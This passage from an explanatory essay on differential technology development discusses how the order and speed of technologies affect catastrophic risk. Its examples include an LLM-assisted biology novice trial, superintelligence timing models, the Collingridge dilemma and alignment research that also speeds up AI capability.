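|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory automation | Raises | Engineered pathogens | More people can do difficult biological work |
| Screening of DNA orders | Lowers | Misuse of DNA synthesis | Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders |
| Vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses | Lower | Engineered pathogens | Fewer people fall ill |
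| Quantum-resistant encryption | Lowers | Quantum computers | Messages stay secret |
| Cheap DNA sequencing | Raises | Loss of genetic privacy | More people can read someone's genome |
| Missile shield | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | It may stop missiles, but may also encourage a first strike |

A technology can also change how well a protection works. If laboratories can make DNA on their own machines, suppliers who screen mail orders will no longer see every request, so their screening will cover less of the risk even though it is as good as before. Readers who look at only one row of the table would miss this effect.

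The table shows the direction of each effect but not its size. A laboratory tool that makes an attack 1 percent more likely would have the same entry as one that makes it ten times more likely. Few of these effects have been measured, but researchers have tried to measure how AI affects what beginners can do in a biology laboratory.

### A trial of AI assistance for laboratory novices

If the difficulty of laboratory work has been an unintended protection against bioweapons, AI could weaken it by helping untrained people. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests don't measure whether a beginner can follow the models' advice with real equipment.

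*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without LLMs, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers, were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

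The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The other results look slightly more favourable to AI. In the LLM group, 68.8 percent of participants kept their cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. LLM users also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

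The trial was too small to settle whether AI made a difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without LLMs and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result on the main measure is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but the combined estimate is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from these models.

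Part of the difficulty was getting useful help from the models, which often gave wrong sequences and materials for the cloning task. Beginners may not have known enough to notice these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. These obstacles might be smaller for trained biologists, whom the trial did not study.

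The tasks were also easier in some ways than a real project, because participants did the steps separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. Much stronger models have appeared since, and no comparable laboratory trial of them seems to have been published. The figure of 1.4 is therefore an uncertain estimate for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

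### Risk compensation and the prospect of geoengineering

People sometimes respond to a protection by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that American drivers had offset the benefits of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. The evidence is mixed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of compensation. Compensation can therefore occur without cancelling the benefit, and its size has to be measured in each case.

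People worry that the prospect of protection from climate change could make society less careful before that protection exists. Carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Either might reduce the harm from past emissions. But if people expect such a technology to solve the problem, they may see less reason to pay for clean energy now, and the expectation alone would then obstruct clean energy.

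*The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of 984 American adults, some of whom read about carbon removal before answering questions about climate policy. Reading about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn reduced support for cutting emissions. This effect was stronger among conservatives, although in some cases other effects of the information partly offset it. Reading about planting forests did not make climate change seem less threatening.

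An experiment on solar geoengineering had the opposite result. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere spent more than the others. The data suggested they saw the spraying itself as a threat. The two studies differ in technology, country and measure, so they don't contradict each other. A plausible explanation is that people's motivation weakens when a technology reassures them and strengthens when it frightens them.

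The fear that a technology will make people relax other precautions can do harm even when people do not relax them. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. The others kept contributing when geoengineering was used, but the deciding players expected them to stop. Many therefore refused to use it, which left their groups worse off.

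All three experiments concern individuals, while governments and companies make most of the decisions that determine emissions. They can delay cuts by writing future carbon removal into their plans, whatever the public thinks. Suppose a government allows an extra 10 million tonnes of emissions because it expects to remove the same amount later. If the technology removes only 4 million tonnes, the other 6 million stay in the air, and the climate is worse off than if nobody had proposed the technology.

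## How the order of arrival changes total risk

Some dangers grow the longer people are exposed to them. Each year with large nuclear arsenals brings some chance of nuclear war, so two such years are about twice as dangerous as one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this state risk. Other dangers, which he calls step risks, come from making a change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the creation of the first superintelligence as an example. The danger would rise sharply during or soon after that event and then stop growing, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent later ones.

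Moving faster reduces state risk by shortening the time spent in a dangerous condition. It doesn't reduce step risk, and may increase it if people need the time to prepare.

Suppose a civilisation has to get through several steps. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a catastrophe at the first step, *p*₂ the chance at the second if it survives the first, and so on. Let *H* be the accumulated state risk, which is the hazard rate multiplied by the number of years. The chance of survival is then

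*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*) × e^(−*H*)

If two steps carry risks of 10 and 8 percent, and fifty years pass at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, *S* is 0.90 × 0.92 × e^(−0.05), or about 79 percent.

### Two technologies in either order

Setting state risk aside for now, suppose technology A carries a 10 percent step risk and technology B an 8 percent step risk. If neither affects the other's risk, their order makes no difference, because the chance of avoiding both risks is 0.90 × 0.92 either way. Order matters when the arrival of one changes the risk of the other. In the table, A changes B's risk, but B does not change A's.

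| If A comes first, B's step risk | Total risk, A first | Total risk, B first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 2% | 11.8% | 17.2% |
| Stays at 8% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Rises to 20% | 28.0% | 17.2% |

In the top row, A should come first even though it is more dangerous than B, while in the bottom row B should come first.

Efforts to bring about the better order may themselves add risk. In the top row, if rushing A to put it first makes A more dangerous, the advantage disappears once A's step risk reaches about 15.5 percent. If people delay B instead, and the whole sequence takes longer to complete, state risk builds up in the extra years. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, about 63 extra years would cancel the advantage, but at 1 percent a year, about six would be enough.

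### Superintelligence and nanotechnology

The best-known dispute about order concerns superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, particularly machines that copy themselves. In a passage from a 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence first, which corresponds to the top row of the table. He expected a superintelligence to advise on policy and to speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would soon follow the dangerous machines. He allowed one possible exception, because nanotechnology would greatly help with "uploading" (copying a human mind into a computer), and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence that way.

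In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the argument to other threats. A superintelligence could deal with almost all natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, although the risk from these is small over the periods that matter here. It could also reduce many human-made dangers, including accidents.

Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would put the world in the bottom row of the table. Bostrom's point about faster progress doesn't answer this, because faster progress would bring new weapons sooner as well as new defences, and attackers need only one weapon that the defences cannot stop. Still, Nielsen has come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, though he finds the prospect unsettling.

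Nielsen also doubts that making one AI system safe would make the others safe. Small teams can often outperform, within a few years, a system that took an enormous team to build, and armed forces have their own plans for AI. If Nielsen is right, the danger would continue after the first superintelligence arrived, and AI would bring a state risk as well as a step risk. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI this way, with each month of operating a powerful model adding state risk and each advance to a stronger model adding step risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which increases the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. In Gan's model, delay therefore reduces total risk only if safety researchers use the extra time to remove more risk than the longer exposure adds.

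### What a year's delay of superintelligence might do

McAleese tries to quantify the choice. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence, one with beneficial goals, would end all later existential risk. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by one percentage point.

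McAleese takes his estimates for other dangers from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural threats together. McAleese's total for state risks is about 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk from AI as it added from these sources. He thinks that if these were the only other dangers, people could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

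That estimate of state risk may be too low. *Superintelligence* also treats state risk as small compared with the step risk from AI, but *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, reports a counter-argument from Kenzi Amodei. It is based on the "Great Filter", the hypothesis that something prevents nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity and has nothing to do with AI, waiting could be much more dangerous than Ord's figures suggest.

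The step risks from other technologies are larger. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and he gives two broader groups of human-made risks chances of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together, these risks come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent estimate for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying superintelligence might reduce total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI's or growing. He also thinks one more year of delay might still help, though hundreds of years probably would not.

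His figures support a year's delay more strongly than he suggests. Someone deciding whether to wait another year needs to know how much each risk would change in that year, and the totals for the century don't show this. Spread evenly, the 8 percent comes to about 0.09 percent a year. If AI's risk is 50 percent, a year's delay reduces total risk if alignment research lowers AI's risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points in that year. Even if McAleese's guess of one point a year is twenty times too high, a year's delay would still reduce total risk.

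This result holds only if delay has no other effect on the danger from AI. McAleese worries that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, so that many more groups could build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team. If this added one percentage point a year to AI's risk, it would cancel the whole benefit of the research. He also doubts that people could coordinate well enough to slow every dangerous technology, though he would prefer that in principle. Slowing them all would give researchers more time for alignment without having to face the other technologies first.

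### Speeding up all technology equally

People cannot always choose which technology to speed up. A tax break for research, for example, may help almost every field. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technologies by the same proportion would usually make long-term survival more likely, even if technology is currently becoming more dangerous.

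In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which keeps advancing. Each level then contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, after which it is safe. If the stage lasts a hundred years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance is 9.5 percent. People alive at the time might think the acceleration had been a mistake, because they would reach the dangerous stage sooner.

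If the world never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is certain in the long run however fast technology advances, so acceleration cannot make it more likely. But acceleration can make it happen sooner, which matters to everyone who would have lived in the meantime. Stopping would not prevent the catastrophe in this model either, because a world that stays at any risky level of technology forever will eventually be destroyed.

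The result therefore depends on whether the future will be safe, and the simple model gives no reason to expect that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. In a second model, a planner decides what share *x* of the possible consumption *A* people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard rate is

*h* = *kA*^α*x*^β

where *k*, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. Let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles *A* and people go on consuming the same amount as before, *x* halves. The hazard rate is then multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², so it also halves. Society can become safer without becoming poorer, as long as β is larger than α.

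The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value fast enough, the planner accepts a rising hazard rate while people are still poor, then later spends so much on safety that the rate falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have described pollution the same way. If extra consumption keeps too much of its value, the hazard rate falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

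Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with a present hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, which rises for about another 25 years and then falls. In their simulation, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year jump in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The assumption about wealth has some support. Clancy notes that health research has grown as a share of all research, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people buy health care largely to protect themselves, whereas the benefits of preventing a global catastrophe go mostly to others. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, one commenter objects that fear of being conquered can make countries build dangerous weapons however rich they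 are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result. They also say the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways the world in their model becomes safe.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology, as it does with step risk. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever people do it, doing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk. But ten risky experiments in one year may be more dangerous than one a year for ten years, because people have less time to learn from each one before starting the next.

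Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent in each stage, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk falls by about 29 percent if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises by about 41 percent if ζ is 1.5.

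A good safety policy can make acceleration less dangerous. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration increases total risk only if ζ is above 5, given the values used in the simulation. This threshold is probably too high, because the model assumes that a single safety measure can protect against many experiments, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that other measures, such as safety equipment, have to be paid for separately in every laboratory.

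In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimises total risk and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". A positive rate can still be lower than the present one, so this finding doesn't show that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, draws that conclusion from it and advises executives to outrun risk.

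Suppose that at today's speed the world faces 1 percent state risk and 4 percent step risk, and that ζ is 2. Halving the speed doubles the state risk to 2 percent and halves the step risk to 2 percent, so the total falls from about 5 percent to about 4. If the state risk were 4 percent and the step risk 1 percent, doubling the speed would reduce the total by the same amount. The case for general acceleration therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from existing technologies and how much from developing new ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate of this.

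### Clancy's estimate of the returns to science

A government may accept some extra risk in return for better medicine and higher incomes. Clancy includes these benefits in his preferred model, in which the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The main harm he considers is that faster science would bring forward a "time of perils", in which many more people could engineer deadly viruses.

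Leaving aside the end of civilisation, he finds that the benefits of science outweigh this harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 percent of the population each year. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year. He compares this threshold with forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 170 participants. About half were experts on the risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

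The participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 1.22 percent by 2030 and 8 percent by 2050, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.25 percent and 1.5 percent. The experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 0.35 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, each such pandemic would have to kill more than 40 percent of humanity on average to reach Clancy's threshold. His conclusion that ordinary catastrophes don't outweigh the benefits of science therefore holds even under the more pessimistic forecasts, although the forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

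Extinction can reverse the conclusion because it also destroys the future. Suppose faster science adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If the future is worth a hundred years of today's welfare, the expected loss is a hundredth of a year's welfare. If it is worth a million years, the expected loss is a hundred years' welfare.

Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, compared with a 20-fold difference for deaths in general. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures should oppose faster science if they value the future at more than a hundred years of today's welfare, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future enormously to reach the same view. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but neither group has a record of predicting extinction,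 so there is no direct way to check which is right.

### When technologies do not speed up together

Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent all technology as a single quantity in their main model, so the ability to engineer viruses and the ability to make vaccines against them always arrive in the same order. The model therefore cannot show what happens if only one arrives earlier. They acknowledge this, and think that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

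They also show how badly an uneven acceleration could turn out. In their example, the hazard rate is the danger from technology multiplied by a factor for safety measures, which improve on their own timetable. This factor falls as (1 + *t*)^(−2), where *t* is time. If the danger from technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the accumulated risk *H* is 2, and civilisation has about a 13.5 percent chance of surviving. If technology speeds up so that its danger grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, while the safety measures keep to their old timetable, *H* is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

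As a less extreme example, suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in year 20 and a complete defence in year 60, with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year in between. The table shows what happens if work on one or both advances a quarter faster.

| What speeds up | Danger begins | Danger ends | Length | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 60 | 40 years | 3.9% |
| Both | Year 16 | Year 48 | 32 years | 3.1% |
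| Dangerous technology only | Year 16 | Year 60 | 44 years | 4.3% |
| Defence only | Year 20 | Year 48 | 28 years | 2.8% |

Speeding up both is better than doing nothing, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model predicts, but speeding up the defence alone is better still.

The same difference explains how McAleese can favour delaying AI while Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour faster progress in general. McAleese assumes that alignment researchers would keep working at their usual pace while superintelligence is delayed. If all progress sped up, alignment research would speed up too, so superintelligence could arrive earlier without researchers being less prepared for it.

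Few policies speed up everything equally. The grant that Clancy imagined for improving scientific institutions, for example, would speed up academic biology more than AI. The result could resemble the second row of the table if the defence against engineered viruses comes from academic vaccine research, but would be closer to the third row if it comes from AI.

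## Judging in advance whether a technology will raise or lower risk

Speeding up a defence reduces risk only if it really is a defence, and people have often misjudged what a new technology would do.

### Two failures of foresight

Sandberg recounts that Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the weapon would make war more terrible. "No, it will make war impossible," Maxim answered. Many people made the same claim about other weapons, usually arguing that war would become too horrible for anyone to tolerate. The Spectator's *Invention and War* (1908) objected that experience gave this claim very little support. Six years later the First World War began, and its armies used machine guns throughout.

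Maxim understood how his gun worked but was wrong about how governments would respond to it. His judgment was also unreliable because he had a financial interest in selling guns.

Soviet officials failed to foresee the military use of Pyotr Ufimtsev's research. In the 1960s Ufimtsev, a physicist, was studying how surfaces and edges reflect radar waves. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* dates the paper to 1966. According to a memoir quoted by Greenspun (2016) in *History of Stealth Aircraft*, Denys Overholser came across it nine years later. Overholser was a radar specialist at Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that designed secret aircraft. He saw that engineers could calculate an aircraft's radar reflection before building it, which led to ECHO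 1, a computer program that shaped the design of the F-117 stealth aircraft (Lockheed Martin, *Denys Overholser*, 2026).

The censors considered the paper alone, but its military value depended on a computer program that nobody had written yet. Keeping it secret might have delayed American stealth aircraft, but it would not have given the Soviet Union any of its own, because Soviet engineers could have read the paper years before Overholser did.

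### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, whole suburbs depended on cars before anyone understood what exhaust fumes did to city air.

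*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions three assumptions behind the Collingridge dilemma, which, taken literally, means that nobody can ever control a technology well. The assumptions concern time, knowledge and the power of the people involved.

The assumption about knowledge is the easiest to challenge, because a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that chemists already know what exhaust gases do, however novel the engine. He thinks most successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years were of this kind. Regulators usually acted late, for example after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they caught up. This was good enough only because the damage was gradual and mostly reversible.

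Strong control over a technology can also make up for weak knowledge of its risks. Collingridge regarded civil nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, yet Parson counts it as a success. Engineers could not foresee every way a reactor might fail, but the danger was concentrated in a few plants with trained staff, and engineers could add several layers of protection to each plant. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people at the time, and one estimate projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Parson compares this with an estimate that pollution from coal power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. On these figures, coal has so far been deadlier than nuclear power, though many people feared nuclear power more. However, a few decades is a short record for rare disasters, and Parson excludes nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons from his favourable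 verdict.

He finds three kinds of risk much harder to manage:

- **Harms that work in a way nobody knew about.** Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced ammonia in refrigerators and made them safer for their owners. In the 1970s, chemists discovered that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.
- **Harms that depend mostly on how people respond.** If parents could choose genes for intelligence, for example, competition between families might do more damage than the procedure itself.
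- **Harms from a vague collection of technologies under one name.** Parson includes AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology here. An assessor can hardly say whether "AI" reduces risk, but might be able to say whether a program that screens DNA orders does.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma by arguing that people who can't foresee mistakes should choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling describe several ways of doing this, such as keeping alternatives available, avoiding large fixed costs and building many small units rather than a few huge ones. A city that has bought fifty small generators can replace them one at a time if they turn out to be harmful. But building small units sacrifices economies of scale, and the advice fails when the first mistake is irreversible, as the release of an engineered virus might be.

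A funder can avoid part of the dilemma by funding defences instead. For example, a funder who doesn't know which virus will cause the next pandemic can still support vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses.

### When anticipation is easier

Sandberg accepts that people often judge technologies badly, but thinks some cases are fairly obvious. Solar power is roughly good, and a new poison that lasts for decades in the environment is roughly bad. He gives three conditions that make a useful judgement more likely.

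A technology's risk is easier to judge in advance when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be more destructive than ordinary explosives. The risk is equally plain in research meant to make a dangerous virus more transmissible.

A technology's effects are also easier to predict when progress is incremental. Language models that write slightly better text each year will foreseeably help people write more convincing scams. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that keeping one's genome private will foreseeably become almost impossible.

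The last condition is that the technology spreads slowly or unevenly, so people can observe its effects in some places before it reaches the rest. Car makers, for example, had decades to learn from crashes. Slow spread would not help with a technology that could cause a global disaster the first time someone used it.

These conditions make it easier to predict what a technology can do, but its overall effect on risk may still be uncertain. Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear bomb, but not whether having one would make governments more cautious. Sandberg expects judgements to be most reliable when a protective technology acts directly on the danger, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects.

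### The record of long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of experts judged just under half of the forecasts to be correct and on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. This agrees with Sandberg's point about incremental progress, because computing had improved along a steady trend.

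Recent forecasts of AI have underestimated how quickly it would improve. In the 2022 tournament that Clancy used for his estimates of pandemic risk, participants also predicted how well AI would do on various tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked their predictions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three written benchmarks. Forecasting test scores about three years ahead should be much easier than predicting how a technology will affect the risk of war.

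A correct forecast can also mislead people if it helped cause what it predicted. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume that demand will grow a lot, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity, and demand grows as predicted. A forecast that a rival country will build a dangerous weapon could work similarly if it persuades a government to start building one and the rival responds by building its own.

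### Disputes about facts, ownership and values

Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive. His five examples seem to involve three different kinds of disagreement, often mixed together.

Some of the disagreement over whether a technology raises or lowers risk is factual. A second-strike force, meaning the nuclear weapons a country could still launch after being attacked, threatens devastation in order to deter an attack. Whether it makes war less likely depends on the owner's military doctrine, its relations with its rivals and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. The dispute over Reagan's missile shield also concerns how frightened governments behave. Maxim's deterrence argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than it was for machine guns, because a leader who expects to lose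 the whole country has more reason to hold back than one who expects to lose an army.

Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but their effect depends on who has them. A government could vaccinate its own people and then release the disease, or deny the vaccine to an enemy. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI, but they might also let a company or government influence what people think. Nielsen says much depends on choices people make during development, such as who owns the devices and how secure they are.

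Geoengineering involves all three kinds of disagreement. Scientists can study whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would disrupt the Indian monsoon. Bostrom worried mainly about ownership, because he opposed methods that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. People who agreed about the monsoon and trusted whoever was in charge could still disagree about values, such as whether a cooler planet justifies a risk to some people's harvests. The dispute over surveillance is also partly about values. Bostrom listed surveillance in 2002 among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Someone who agreed with Bostrom about the risk might still refuse to give up the privacy.

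More research can narrow a factual dispute. A funder can sometimes address concerns about ownership by attaching conditions to its money, such as requiring that every country be able to buy the vaccine it funds. No expert can settle a dispute about values on behalf of the people affected, but it may not need to be settled before anyone acts. Sandberg observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. For example, supporters and opponents of brain-computer interfaces can both want them to be hard to hack.

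Nielsen recommends that several independent evaluators from different backgrounds assess each line of work and regularly reassess it. Genus and Stirling report a case that illustrates the risk of relying on one expert. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure.

### Whether the approach favours technologists

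Nielsen also objects on political grounds that differential technology development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, and so moves power towards the people who understand and build it. He thinks its supporters resemble, in this respect, those who want almost no limits on technology. People who have no say over which technologies enter their lives gain little from more technology that they didn't choose either.

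Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, review military and medical research and find it plausible that new technical abilities tend to benefit the rich and powerful most when a society is already unequal. They also identify kinds of research that can reduce inequality.

Restricting technology doesn't avoid the problem. Parson wants regulators to act earlier, while the evidence is still weak, and admits that this would shift some authority from democratic bodies to technical ones. Leaving everything to the market gives the choice to companies and their investors. The objection is therefore more a reason to be careful about who runs the approach than a reason to reject it. A parliament or a citizens' panel could decide which risks matter most and what people should give up to reduce them, and technical experts could then advise on which technologies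 would help. Cheap protections that people can use themselves, such as masks, also concentrate power much less than a surveillance system does.

### Research that advances both safety and danger

Some research makes a technology both safer and more powerful. AI alignment is the most disputed case. Nielsen thinks some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence and may have been harmful overall.

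A technology meant to lower risk could also raise it, as reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model to give answers people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method as a way of getting AI to do what people want. It also made language models much more pleasant to use and easier to sell, and a company that sells more can afford to train a more powerful model.

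A project's effect on risk depends on how much it speeds up a protective technology compared with the dangerous one. Suppose powerful AI would arrive ten years before reliable methods of aligning it, and a research project brings those methods forward by three years. If the project also brings powerful AI forward by one year, the period of vulnerability shrinks from ten years to eight. If it brings powerful AI forward by four years, the period grows to eleven, so the project increases risk even though it achieved its aim. Both changes are smaller if a company would have done the same research a few months later anyway.

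AI companies often argue that they must build more advanced systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for any single system, but objects that building such systems will also lead to many others that are more capable and not aligned.

Some safety work seems separable from progress in AI capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the data used to train language models. The models then resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The researchers saw neither a loss of unrelated abilities nor a general improvement, so the method itself would not bring more powerful AI closer. It could still do so commercially if customers' trust in the product increased sales. The protection was incomplete because the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

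A funder can therefore ask whether companies would pay for the safety research even if they cared only about sales. If they would, a grant for it probably adds little safety and may speed up the product. Removing knowledge that few customers want is a better candidate for a grant than making a chatbot follow instructions.

### Conditions for a technological fix

A technology may not work even when people agree that it would be protective. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson gave three conditions under which research is likely to solve a social problem. They compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read and, as Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes*, thought research had been much more productive for vaccination, although both had been studied extensively.

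Sandberg borrows three conditions for judging protective technologies. First, the technology itself should produce most of the effect that solves the problem. A vaccine does this because it produces immunity in very different children, whereas a reading method depends heavily on the teacher and the home. Second, people should be able to judge the result by criteria that few would dispute, such as the number of measles cases. Third, the research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists, since entirely new tools may take too long or never work.

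Encryption that resists quantum computers does well on all three counts. The protection lies in the mathematics, experts can test it by trying to break it, and cryptographers already have decades of similar work to build on. AI alignment does worse, because people disagree about whose values an AI system should follow and researchers have no settled method to improve. Alignment is no less important, but these problems make progress on it less certain.

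Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat the conditions as a way to screen technologies within a wider decision process. This seems the right use for them, because a funder who applied them as a strict test would support only work on easy problems.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A funder who is not sure whether a technology is protective can still decide whether to speed it up. Let *b* be the benefit if the technology is protective, *c* the harm if it is not, and *p* the probability that it is protective. The expected gain is

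*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the benefit and the harm are equally large, the funder should act when *p* is above 50 percent. The threshold rises to 75 percent if the harm would be three times the benefit, and falls to 25 percent if the harm would be a third of the benefit.

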